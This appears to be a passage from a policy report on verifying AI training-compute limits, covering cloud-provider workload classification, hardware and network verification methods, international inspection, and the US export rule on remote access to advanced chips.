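In the first step of the method, each provider compares a job with three limits, on the total operations its chips could perform, the chips' speed, and the rate at which the machines exchange data. The provider labels the job "training" if the customer says so or if it exceeds all three limits, "potentially training" if it exceeds only some of them, and "non-training" if it exceeds none. The second step adds up each customer's suspected training jobs over every possible period, including jobs that ran one after another and jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If their combined operations or speed exceeds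 a limit, a regulator inspects the customer.

The main argument for this method is that a customer can add misleading activity to a training run but can't remove the operations that training requires, so a disguised run will still exceed the limits. Splitting a run into consecutive parts doesn't help the customer much either, because each part uses less total compute but the chips work just as fast. Heim and colleagues had already recommended for this reason that providers track speed as well as total compute.

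This only works if the speed limit is low. Seferis and Fist would set it so that a developer working just under the limit would need three or four years to train a frontier model. The EU threshold of 10^25 operations, spread over three years, comes to about 1.06 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is the peak speed of 107 H100s. Anyone who rented more than that, even for a few days, would go on the list for inspection. That would include every large inference service, and the small training job described earlier if it ran on 128 chips.

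Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because they expect that only a few companies will be able to pay for frontier training, so only a few will need inspection. This is fairly plausible at a threshold of 10^26 operations, since the speed limit would rise to about 1,070 H100s, but much less plausible at 10^25. In either case, the method gives the regulator a list of large customers, and an inspector would still have to find out whether any of them crossed the threshold.

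Rahman and Tajdari think that detecting split runs depends on each provider being able to classify its own customers' jobs reliably, while Seferis and Fist think that rough labels are enough. They disagree mostly about how many inspections a regulator is willing to carry out. Rough labels are enough if the regulator will inspect every large customer, but if it wants to avoid inspecting inference services, it needs a classifier that works even when a customer is trying to fool it.

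### Do the assumptions hold?

Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training. That may be true of the largest runs, but a legal threshold can be much lower. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, a developer needs about 3,250 H100s to reach 10^25 operations in 90 days, a fifth of the cluster that Meta used for Llama in 2024. Far more than ten companies can probably supply that many. Reaching 10^26 operations in the same time takes 32,500 H100s, which makes the assumption more believable.

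Heim and colleagues made the related argument that a developer would need more than ten providers to keep every part of a next-generation run below the threshold. They assumed a threshold slightly above the largest existing models and a next generation that used about ten times as much compute. A run that exceeds the threshold by less needs fewer providers, so the argument is weakest for runs just above the threshold, where companies have the most to gain from appearing to be below it.

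The second assumption is that providers know who their customers are. They already collect names, billing addresses, payment details and internet addresses, but a determined customer can falsify much of this. The provider would have to find out who ultimately owns or controls the company that signs the contract, as banks do for their riskier clients. That is reasonable when a customer spends millions of dollars on chips, but it becomes a much larger task if the rule covers everyone who rents more than about 100 chips.

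Knowing the customer is of limited use unless providers also share what they know, because if a run is split between two providers, each could classify its half correctly and have no reason to report it. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that providers share this information only partially today. They suggest that providers could report large jobs under code numbers instead of names to protect customers' privacy. But the method adds up jobs for each customer, so every provider would have to use the same code for a company and its subsidiaries. Providers in different countries would have to agree on this, and exchanging customer information with competitors may raise antitrust issues.

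Finally, the argument depends on developers being unwilling to wait years for a training run to finish. Seferis and Fist estimate that a typical frontier run takes about 100 days and assume that no developer would accept one longer than about 18 months. They count the method as a success if evading it would stretch the run to three years or more, because the frontier will have advanced by then.

The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested reduced training speed by 28–69%. If the same slowdowns applied to a large run, 90 days of training would take between 125 and 293 days, still well within the 18 months. The run would also cost up to about three times as much, which may deter a commercial developer more than the delay would.

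A long delay doesn't satisfy the law either, because the EU threshold applies to the total compute, however many years the developer takes to reach it. But a developer willing to wait may not need to split a run. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of capability to about a third each year. If that continued for three years, a developer could match a model that takes 10^26 operations today with about 3.7 × 10^24, and legally stay below the EU threshold.

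Seferis and Fist say their method would fail if separate clusters could train parts of one model with almost no exchange of data, because nothing in the network records would connect the clusters. They cite experiments that reduced communication about 500-fold, but only with models of up to about a billion parameters on 32 chips. They expect a frontier-scale version to exchange enough data for providers to notice. The experiments date from 2023 and 2024, so a regulator would want newer evidence before relying on that expectation.

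The method therefore looks fairly promising for very large runs by companies that rent from a few cooperating providers. It is much weaker for a run slightly above 10^25, because there are more possible providers and more innocent customers of similar size.

### Developers that own their data centres

All of this depends on the provider being a separate company with no reason to hide its customer's work. Many of the largest developers, including Meta, train models in their own data centres. In other cases the two companies are separate but have close financial ties. In 2024, Heim and colleagues gave OpenAI and Microsoft, and Anthropic and Amazon, as examples. A provider that profits from a developer's success has less reason to question the developer's figures.

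Heim and colleagues would count a company that supplies chips to its own researchers as a provider, so that it can't avoid a provider's legal duty by describing the work as internal. But the company would then be reporting on itself, and the use of cloud providers was supposed to improve on self-reporting.

Technical monitoring is also less reliable when the developer owns the hardware. A cloud customer controls the software it runs, but the provider controls the system that records power and chip activity. A developer that owns its hardware controls both, so it could invent the readings or send the regulator a recording of an old inference job while the chips train a new model. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that a better classifier can't solve this, because its input data may be false. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) adds that current chips offer few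 measurements that an outsider can trust and that a resourceful owner can modify them.

Rahman and Tajdari's accuracy figures therefore apply to an owner only if the chips themselves protect the readings from tampering. A regulator could instead install its own probe on the power supply, as in Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment. The owner would then have to change how the training runs to hide it. But the regulator would need access to the building and probably staff on site, and nobody has tried this on a cluster of thousands of chips.

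The chip supplier still has records of how many chips it sold to the developer, and the electricity company has records of how much power the site uses. A regulator could use these to estimate the most computing the site could have done, much as it could with a cloud bill. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections and whistleblower schemes for developers of this kind. The European Commission has since announced a whistleblower channel.

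## Can hardware or inspectors prove what chips were used for?

A company that runs its own data centre controls both the chips and the readings from them, so an outsider needs evidence that the company can't easily fake. Researchers have proposed chips that save traces of the models they train or sign reports about the software they run. They have also proposed that inspectors repeat part of the work, or slow down the network so that large training runs become impractical.

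These methods could give good evidence about a single job. Proving that no job exceeded a limit is much harder, because an inspector then has to account for nearly everything the chips did.

### Saved weights and training records

Many later proposals build on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). A chip used in training holds some of the model's weights in its memory. At random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's example, the chip's built-in software would copy these weights and calculate a hash, a short fingerprint that anyone can recalculate from the same data but that doesn't reveal the data. The owner would keep the copy, and the hash would stay on the chip or go to a server the inspector trusts. The moments have to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in other weights just beforehand.

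The owner also keeps a "training transcript" for each model, containing the training data in order, the settings, and copies of the whole model saved at regular intervals. An inspector picks chips at random from a register of all the owner's chips, checks their serial numbers, looks for tampering and reads the hashes. For each hash, the owner has to produce a transcript of a training run that leads to the hashed weights. The transcript shows how large the run was.

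Random selection keeps the number of inspections fairly low. Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s and spreads a forbidden run of about 10^25 operations over a year. At peak speed, the run needs only 314 chips, or 0.31% of the total. There is a 95% chance that any one of those chips saved a snapshot within a given month, so each inspection has about a 0.298% chance of finding the run. The chance of missing it after n inspections is:

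(1 − 0.00298)^n

This falls to 10% after about 771 inspections a year. A run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations needs many more chips, so 60 inspections are enough.

Shavit guarantees this detection rate only for runs that reach twice the limit, because a snapshot taken before a run crosses the limit isn't evidence of a violation. Inspectors could also cover runs between the limit and twice the limit by basing the calculation on half the limit, which would roughly double the number of inspections.

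Transcripts also make splitting harder. An owner might report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one stopped. Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that an inspector can regenerate from a short number. But fine-tuning legitimately starts from an existing model, so the rule would need an exception, and the inspector would then also need the original model's transcript.

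### Re-running a sample

An owner could invent a training transcript, and repeating the whole run to check it would take as much computing as the original. Inspectors could instead choose two consecutive saved copies of the model, train the first on the recorded data, and check whether the result is close to the second. The two won't match exactly, because small differences between chips build up during training.

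Computer scientists developed this check in 2021 so that developers could prove they had trained a model, and others have since published ways to fool it. A developer hiding a violation is harder to catch, because it knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on a fake transcript than on the original run. Shavit leaves a provably secure version to future research. Inspectors have one advantage, which is that the owner must commit to a transcript before knowing which tests the inspectors will use.

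Re-running can show that a declared run happened roughly as described, including its size and data. But it requires the model, code and data, which are a developer's most valuable secrets. Under Shavit's proposal, the owner would first hand over only hashes of these files, then later load the files themselves into a separate group of chips that both sides trust. These chips would have no outside connection, and only the result of the check would leave. The facility could not be tiny, since even 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would need about 11 days to re-run 1% of the training of Llama 3.1 405B.

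Inspectors could check inference in a similar way if they had a reliable record of what went in and out. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose devices that hash everything passing through the cables between a cluster and the outside world. An auditor could later demand the data behind any hash and have a protected facility check it. This is meant to stop an owner from secretly getting the results of an undeclared job out of the building. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, but that estimate is a poor guide to the cost of equipping a large data centre.

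### Signed reports from secure chips

Nvidia already sells a feature called Confidential Computing on the H100. Each chip contains secret keys installed at the factory, checks at startup that its built-in software is approved, and uses the keys to sign a report that others can verify. With further development, such reports could also cover the size of a job.

But Nvidia built the product to protect data in shared cloud computers, where the threat is other software. A regulator would be relying on it against the chip's owner, who can take the chip apart. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the H100 version works only for jobs on one chip, so it is useless for a frontier run. Nvidia has said a later generation would support larger groups of chips, but this is a vendor's promise about a commercial security product. The H100 also has counters that track operations, though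 its owner can access them through the chip's built-in software.

Another option is to put a separate secure processor next to each AI chip, inside a box that disables the chip if someone opens it. The processor could count the chip's operations, save parts of its memory or control which other chips it can communicate with. Engineers could add this box to existing chips. But all of a chip's data may have to pass through the processor, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published estimate of how much that would slow the chip.

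### Limits on the network

Separate copies of a chatbot don't need to communicate, unlike chips training one model together. An operator could therefore divide a data centre into "pods" of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider this one of the more promising options. Their report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that supports international limits on AI development. Inspectors would check the cables, install cameras and measure the amount of traffic, without seeing any code.

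In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested the idea on four A100 chips in two machines. Scher supervised the project, so it isn't an independent check of his report. Training two small language models produced 2–3 gigabytes of traffic per second between the machines. Text inference produced about 10 kilobytes per second, and image generation peaked at about 700. A limit of one megabyte per second separated training from inference.

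They also tried a training method in which the machines exchange updates only once every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but each exchange still caused a burst of 150–200 megabytes per second, far above the limit.

A strict network limit would seriously hinder a frontier run. At 16-bit precision, a 405-billion-parameter model takes up 810 gigabytes. Sending one uncompressed copy at one megabyte per second would take more than nine days, so the pods could combine their work fewer than ten times in a 90-day run. A single pod of 128 H100s, at 40% utilisation, would need about six years to perform 10^25 operations. But it would reach 10^22, the training limit in one treaty proposal, in just over two days, so network limits are much more useful for high thresholds than for low ones.

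But a limit of one megabyte per second may be too strict for ordinary use. Sarbakysh and Moskvin roughly estimate that 72 chips running DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, to answer users would need about 1.4 megabytes per second. Loading a model onto the chips also exceeds the limit, so operators would need exceptions that inspectors could check. If the limit were ten megabytes per second, sending the 405-billion-parameter model would take less than a day.

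The researchers' monitoring software ran on the operator's own machines, and they describe it as trivially easy to fake. They didn't test reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference and might fit below the network limit, or methods that train only a small fraction of a model's parameters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. If training this way works at the frontier, a network limit would no longer prevent large runs.

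### How mature are these methods?

The two main sets of ratings mostly agree that the methods that reveal most about a job need the most work.

| Method | Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed records of chip use | High feasibility, under 1 year | No separate rating |
| Re-running a sample of work | Medium, 1–5 years | Needs research and development |
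| Secure processor beside each chip | Medium, 2–5 years | Needs research and development |
| Network limits | High, under 1 year | Near-term with outside equipment, speculative if built into chips |
| Adding up all chip use ("compute accounting") | Medium, under 1 year | No separate rating |

Scher and Thiergart call their estimates rough, and the 2026 ratings are one author's judgement of the published research. The compute accounting estimate looks optimistic. Operators could start adding up their records within a year, but inspectors would still have to verify them, partly by re-running workloads, a method that could take up to five years to develop.

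*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates signed reports as near-term if they use existing commercial features, but says reports that could withstand a hostile government still need research and development. Across 20 mechanisms, it finds that those most useful for a treaty tend to be the least mature. It cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop the on-chip mechanisms, and another four years before enough chips have them.

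Inspectors can already count chips and check how they are connected, but they can't determine from this what the chips are calculating. They could learn much more by reading the code, and Scher and Thiergart point out that such access can substitute for missing technology. A government that refused to let inspectors see its code would have to wait until that technology is ready.

### Why a limit requires accounting for everything

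A developer can prove that a particular training run used 8 × 10^24 operations, which is nearly all a regulator needs to check that run alone. But a legal limit on training caps the size of every run, and the proof doesn't show whether the developer trained a second, larger model on the same chips or kept training the first one after its transcript ended.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues at the research institute RAND, divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that the declared uses of large computing facilities are genuine and allowed, and that there are no undeclared uses. The second task requires accounting for compute even when it is used for work that the limit doesn't cover.

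If nobody recorded what a chip did for an hour, that hour could have been training. A developer could also combine unrecorded hours from many chips over several months. It could use them for a secret model or add them to a model it had declared. An inspector can rule out both only if:

largest verified run + unexplained computing < limit

At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform about 3.1 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. A limit of 10^25 is about 3% of that, so even if the owner declared no training, inspectors would have to verify that about 97% of the computing was something other than training. With a limit of 10^26, they would have to verify about two thirds.

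Shavit reaches the same requirement by considering the inspection of a single chip. If an inspector finds a piece of a model's weights on it, only a matching transcript can show whether the weights came from a large run or a small one. The owner doesn't know which chips the inspector will choose, so it has to keep transcripts for small runs too. The records have to cover every chip, even though inspectors may look at fewer than 1% of them in a year.

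A training limit that binds only a few developers can still require monitoring of every workload in a large facility. To reduce this burden, Baker and colleagues would monitor only facilities with thousands of AI chips, on the assumption that smaller ones can't do enough computing. This works if small facilities can't combine their chips for one run. Inspectors can also use network limits to show that a pod could not have taken part in a large run, without knowing what it did. But every pod that could otherwise take part needs the network limit, including those used only for chatbots, so this is still blanket coverage.

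#### How exact do the accounts have to be?

A chip owner can hide some computing even when its records are complete. Chips often repeat calculations during training because storing the earlier results would take too much memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a declared run of 10^25 operations for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, including repeats. An owner that falsely claimed to have repeated that much work could secretly use 5 × 10^24 operations, half the EU threshold, for something else.

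Power meters could provide a separate check on the total amount of computing, since workload classification identifies only the type of job. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives a formula for the most computing that could be hidden under a given power record. For the 100,000 H100s above, a 5% error in the total would be about 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which is more than the EU threshold but only 15% of a limit of 10^26.

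A domestic regulator may not need such strict proof. It can demand records, question employees and fine companies that lie, so it may accept some unexplained chip time. The case for complete accounting is strongest when the inspector can't do these things, as is usual between rival governments.

### When one government controls the jobs

Within one country, the size of a job is a fairly useful signal when the cloud provider is independent of the developer. Under an international agreement, the government under inspection may control both companies. It could order several companies to train parts of the same model and decide what each one reports.

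*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a RAND model of how someone could disguise the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations each. An inspector who examined only jobs above 10^23 operations would examine none of them.

Shavit's answer is to treat all the companies as a single owner with access to every chip. This makes a run harder to find, because it uses a smaller share of the chips. With ten million H100s worldwide, inspectors would need about 77,000 inspections a year to catch a run of 10^25 operations, compared with 771 for a company that has 100,000 chips. If chips were three times as fast, the run would need fewer of them, and the number of inspections would rise to about 232,000. Shavit estimates that 232 inspectors could do this, fewer than the 280 nuclear inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency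 had in 2021. If there are more chips than Shavit assumed, the number of inspectors needed rises roughly in proportion.

A government might also train a model across many small sites, so Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor data centres with only hundreds or a few thousand chips. If so, an agreement could not exempt a site just because it was too small for a large run on its own.

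Disguising training as inference may be harder than researchers expected in 2024. They suggested that an owner could do it by running the training perhaps 20% slower, a delay a government could easily tolerate. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested whether a power meter outside the chips could detect training hidden in a facility that declared only inference. The most effective disguise needed 93% more compute to train an equally good model, and it still escaped detection in only about one run in seven after a day of monitoring.

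This result helps inspectors, but it applies to training in which the chips update the model together. A determined government might also pay for almost twice the compute. Inspectors would have to install the meter even in facilities whose operators claim to do no training, because a government would hide training there.

### Confidentiality, cost and existing chips

Many developers would object to keeping and sharing this much information. Transcripts contain model weights and code, which Scher and Thiergart expect some governments to guard as closely as the locations of nuclear weapons. Complete records could also include users' private conversations with chatbots, which are irrelevant to a training limit.

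Hashes and a trusted facility could keep most of this from inspectors. But both sides would have to trust the facility's chips and software, and each may suspect the other of installing a way to copy data. Baker and colleagues suggest small clusters that both sides physically guard, though someone still has to build them. Network limits avoid most of the problem because inspectors see only how much data moves, but inspectors also learn less about what the chips are doing.

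The records would be expensive too. Chips have to pause while they save weights, each saved copy of a model may take terabytes of storage, and inspectors need their own chips to re-run the work. Shavit expects these costs to rise roughly in proportion to an owner's total computing, and thinks developers would accept an extra 1% in costs much more readily than 20%. Shavit would like to exempt some chips used for education and small research projects. Inspectors couldn't use the system to check those chips, so there would have to be too few of them to carry out a forbidden run together.

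Chips already in use are a problem for any method that relies on new security features. By 2023, companies had bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the features Shavit's proposal needs. Shavit expected these older chips to matter less as newer ones became faster, but inspectors would still have to find the older chips or account for the computing they could do in secret.

Equipment outside the chips could help sooner. Baker and colleagues propose adding power sensors and network traffic recorders to existing machines, but warn that a determined owner could probably get around the technical methods until researchers solve several problems. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start with little preparation. Their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are, so a government hiding a run could use a small, loyal staff.

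## What happens when a rule counts computing capacity instead of workloads?

On 19 November 2026, a US rule began to require licences for supplying AI chips to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. The limit is roughly 758 H100s, mostly regardless of what the companies run on them. Suppose the customer in the earlier example, who rented 2,000 H100s for 90 days, were Chinese. The cloud provider might never find out whether the customer trained a model above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but under the US rule it would only have to count the chips.

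The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, released "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" on 16 November. It is an interim final rule, so it is already in force while BIS takes comments until 19 January 2027. BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* states that the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

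Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but apparently could rent them abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how demand fell in China and rose in nearby countries, where companies built data centres to sell computing to Chinese customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips.

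### How section 744.24 works

The main provision is section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations. It requires a supplier to have a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives or will give covered companies access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". Aggregate TPP is the sum of the total processing performance of all the chips in a group.

The limit applies to the computing capacity that covered companies can use, not to the data centre's total capacity. A site with 50,000 H100s is below the limit if its only Chinese customer rents 500 of them. Two Chinese customers renting 500 each would apparently put it above the limit, because the wording refers to the combined access of covered "companies".

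#### Linked data centres

An operator can't avoid the limit by dividing the chips between linked sites. BIS adds up the access at "linked data centres", which share computing resources or workloads through a physical or digital connection. If a Chinese company rents 500 H100s at each of two linked sites, BIS counts 1,000.

It is less clear how such a rule would treat unconnected sites. A company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators and run a separate copy of its chatbot at each site. The company would have 7,000 chips, but nothing would obviously link the sites. If it trained a single model across all ten, the shared workload might link them. An operator that saw only its own site would have trouble telling which the company was doing.

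#### Covered customers

A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that China includes Hong Kong for this purpose. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company is therefore covered, even if it rents chips in Singapore.

Law firms differ slightly on how far ownership extends the rule's coverage. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) finds that BIS appears to consider control as well as ownership when identifying an ultimate parent. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says covered customers include companies that people in the listed countries own or control. On that reading, a Singaporean start-up with a controlling investor in Shanghai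 would be covered, even without a parent company in China.

#### Knowledge and the customer's customers

Under US export rules, "knowledge" of a fact includes being aware of a high probability that it is true. BIS also expects a seller to find out who its customer's customers are.

Suppose a server company wants to sell 1,000 H100s to a data centre in Japan. It has to get information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks, including whether anyone in a covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls the customers. It must also be able to give BIS this information. If the data centre already rents 600 H100s to Chinese companies and plans to rent them 300 more, the seller needs a licence. If the data centre has no Chinese customers, the seller can ship the chips, but it has to warn the data centre that a later change could require a licence.

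If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a prohibited use, and the seller has to resolve the doubt before shipping. Poor records can therefore stop a sale under section 744.24, whereas they usually help a developer under the EU or California threshold.

The duty to ask about customers is much wider than the duty to get a licence. A Japanese data centre with only Japanese customers still has to check who owns those customers to show that it is below the limit. But nobody has to look at the customers' code, data or chip readings.

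#### Changes after the sale

Section 744.24 can also apply to chips that a data centre already owns. If the data centre starts renting more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies, BIS treats the change of use as a new "transfer", even though the chips haven't moved. The owner or operator then needs a licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this includes operators that had no part in importing the chips, and that there is no exception for data centres run by US companies.

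Data centres that already provided this much access have 90 days from the effective date, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. WilmerHale finds this part of the rule unclear because BIS doesn't define "significant" computing power, though it seems to mean 12 million TPP. BIS also doesn't say which prohibition a data centre would break by continuing without a licence.

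BIS will review applications case by case, so crossing the limit doesn't automatically end a rental. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, notes that BIS has published no factors for deciding data centres' applications under the new rule. BIS gave applicants more guidance in January 2026, when its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for exports of H200-class chips to China itself. The conditions, published in the Federal Register, included a cap on shipments and rigorous checks by the recipient to keep out unauthorised remote users.

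### What 12 million TPP can do

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the number of H100s at the limit is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

The National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or 223 B300s, would also exceed the limit. Nvidia sells B200s in racks of 72, so five racks would exceed it. In guidance from May 2025, BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. At 700 watts each, 758 H100s draw only about half a megawatt, not counting cooling and other equipment.

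At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, 758 H100s running for a year would perform:

758 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

This is just below the EU threshold of 10^25, which the same chips would reach in about 386 days. They would need more than ten years to reach 10^26. With 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation, they would reach 10^25 in a little over six months.

A few hypothetical rentals by Chinese companies show how differently the two measures work. All the training uses 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation.

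| Rental outside the United States | Aggregate TPP | Above the limit in section 744.24? | Training compute | Above 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s running a chatbot for a year | 15.8 million | Yes | None | No |
| 2,000 H100s training one model for 90 days | 31.7 million | Yes | 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP | No |
| 20,000 H100s training a small model for one day | 317 million | Yes | 6.8 × 10^23 FLOP | No |
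| 750 H100s training one model for 18 months | 11.9 million | No | 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes |

The last row shows a weakness if the aim is to prevent large training runs, because a patient customer can stay below a capacity limit indefinitely. But training this way would be a poor way to compete at the frontier, since the model would take 18 months to train and use less than half the compute that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024.

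#### Inference above the limit

The chatbot in the first row shows the largest difference in coverage. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so 758 H100s at 10% utilisation could produce about 375,000 tokens per second, or 32 billion a day. That is roughly 65 million answers a day if the average answer is 500 tokens long, ignoring the computation needed to process users' questions.

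Such a service would be a false positive under a rule about who trains powerful models. But BIS wants to limit Chinese companies' access to advanced computing, and they need much of it for inference, so ChinaTalk treats the low limit as an advantage. A Chinese company that copies an American model's abilities, or steals the model itself, avoids much of the cost of training but still needs many chips to serve users.

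The limit also covers work that has little to do with this concern. According to the law firms, section 744.24 exempts only certain recommendation systems, so a Chinese carmaker that rents 1,000 H100s to simulate crashes would also exceed the limit. The data centre could explain the carmaker's use in its licence application, and BIS would then have to decide whether to believe the explanation.

#### Chips in the United States

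Section 744.24, as worded, still allows a Chinese company to rent any number of chips in Virginia, because it regulates exports and transfers within foreign countries, and chips in a US data centre have never left the United States. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. Until then, the location of the chips can matter more than their number, since 800 H100s in Japan require a licence and 80,000 in Virginia do not.

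### The older 50% test

BIS also used the new rule to reinterpret an older one. Since November 2023, section 744.23(a)(3) has required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China or another covered country. Many companies understood this to mean exports to the entity itself. BIS now says that "for" has always also covered exports to a data centre where the entity remotely uses more than 50% of the total computing.

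The older section, 744.23, sets its limit at a 50% share of a data centre's computing capacity, with no minimum size. It applies if a Chinese company uses 60 of the H100s in a data centre that has 100, even though all 100 together are far below the 12 million TPP limit in section 744.24. A Chinese company using 4,000 of the H100s in a data centre that has 10,000 is below the 50% limit but at more than five times the limit in section 744.24. Sellers therefore have to ask about customers even at data centres too small to exceed the newer limit.

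The retroactive reading is awkward for companies that relied on BIS's earlier advice. WilmerHale quotes BIS guidance that providing computing capacity as a service was not subject to these regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS guidance on the same section from as recently as 31 May 2026 dealt with a different question, whether the section applied to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, according to Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). BIS now advises companies that broke the reinterpreted rule to disclose this voluntarily. The National Law Review is openly sarcastic about the idea that the prohibition had existed for three years without companies noticing.

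### Where workloads still matter

Two parts of the new rule depend on what the chips are doing.

#### Recommendation systems

A data centre doesn't need a licence under section 744.24 for computing that it provides exclusively for a "commercial recommender system". BIS defines this as a tool "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" products, services or content to users. The system that chooses the next video in an app would qualify, but anything that generates new content would not. The exporter has to report the arrangement to BIS, which has posted reporting instructions that it warns may change.

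The exemption could cover a lot of computing. DayOne, a data-centre company, runs two of the largest sites with Chinese customers in the Malaysian state of Johor. ChinaTalk reports that 69% of DayOne's revenue comes from a company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance, which owns TikTok and also develops large language models. If BIS accepts that most of this computing is for recommendations, much of it could continue without a licence. ChinaTalk quotes Chris McGuire's warning that a broad reading could create "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through".

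Checking such a claim is at least as hard as identifying training. Companies train recommender systems as well as run them, so a classifier that separates training from inference couldn't verify it. A classifier would have to distinguish a model that ranks videos from one that writes text, and some recommender systems now use the same basic design as language models. A single snapshot also can't verify the word "exclusively", because the same chips can do different work later.

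Suppose a Chinese company declares 5,000 H100s as recommender chips but uses them to train a language model for eight hours each night, when fewer people are watching videos. At 40% utilisation, it would perform about 5.7 × 10^22 operations a night and reach 10^25 in less than six months. Its contract, bill and daytime chip activity could fit the declared use. Power and network records from the night would be more useful, but the exporter that files the report may not have them.

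The two law firms' summaries also suggest different answers for customers with mixed workloads. Holland & Knight describes an exemption for computing provided only for recommendations, while WilmerHale describes one for data centres that provide computing only for recommendations. Suppose a Chinese company uses 5,000 H100s for recommendations and 500 for a chatbot. If BIS subtracts the recommender chips, the remaining 500 have about 7.9 million TPP, which is below the limit. If the chatbot makes the whole data centre ineligible for the exemption, all 5,500 chips count and the data centre needs a licence.

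A recommender company may still need a licence even if it is honest about its workloads. The exemption is in section 744.24, and if it doesn't extend to section 744.23, the 50% test would still apply to a data centre where a Chinese video company uses most of the capacity.

#### Models made for Chinese companies

The second exception to simple chip-counting concerns customers that aren't Chinese. In its introduction to the rule, BIS explains that access "for" a covered company includes access for someone who trains models for that company, helps train them or supplies them to it. BIS calls these "SI models", for "super intelligence", apparently meaning AI models generally. Without this clause, a Chinese company could avoid the limit by hiring a developer in Singapore to rent the chips.

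But a data centre can't apply the clause just by knowing who owns a customer and how many chips it rents. If a French developer rents 2,000 H100s to train a model and later sells a copy to a company in Shanghai, the chips were apparently "for" a Chinese company. The data centre would have to know that its customer was training a model and who would receive it. If the developer had no Chinese buyer when it rented the chips, the data centre might not be able to find out until the sale months later.

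It is also unclear how broadly BIS will interpret "providing" a model. It could mean only handing over the model's weights, or it could include selling answers from a model that stays on the developer's servers. The broader meaning would affect many developers with a few Chinese business customers. Holland & Knight expects the clause to increase the checks companies must make on their customers.

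### The AI Diffusion Rule counted sales

The new rule formally replaces the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS published that rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), in January 2025, near the end of the Biden administration, and said in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. The rule sorted countries into tiers, required licences for advanced chips worldwide, and added a control on the weights of some advanced AI models. Some countries had an allocation of total processing performance (TPP). An applicant calculated how much of the allocation a sale would use by adding up the TPP of every chip in it, according to CustomsMobile's reprint of the regulations.

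Smaller buyers could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) reports that suppliers using this exception had to notify BIS about shipments of 3.2 million TPP (about 202 H100s) or more. Some large companies could get a general authorisation to build data centres abroad, but they could place no more than 25% of their total AI computing power outside a group of favoured countries.

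The new limit is less than half the old yearly allowance, and WilmerHale expects more companies to exceed it. The two limits measure different things, however, and the new rule affects a narrower group. A company in a less favoured country that bought 5,000 H100s for local customers would have exceeded the old allowance, but Section 744.24 wouldn't require a licence for the same purchase because none of the customers are Chinese.

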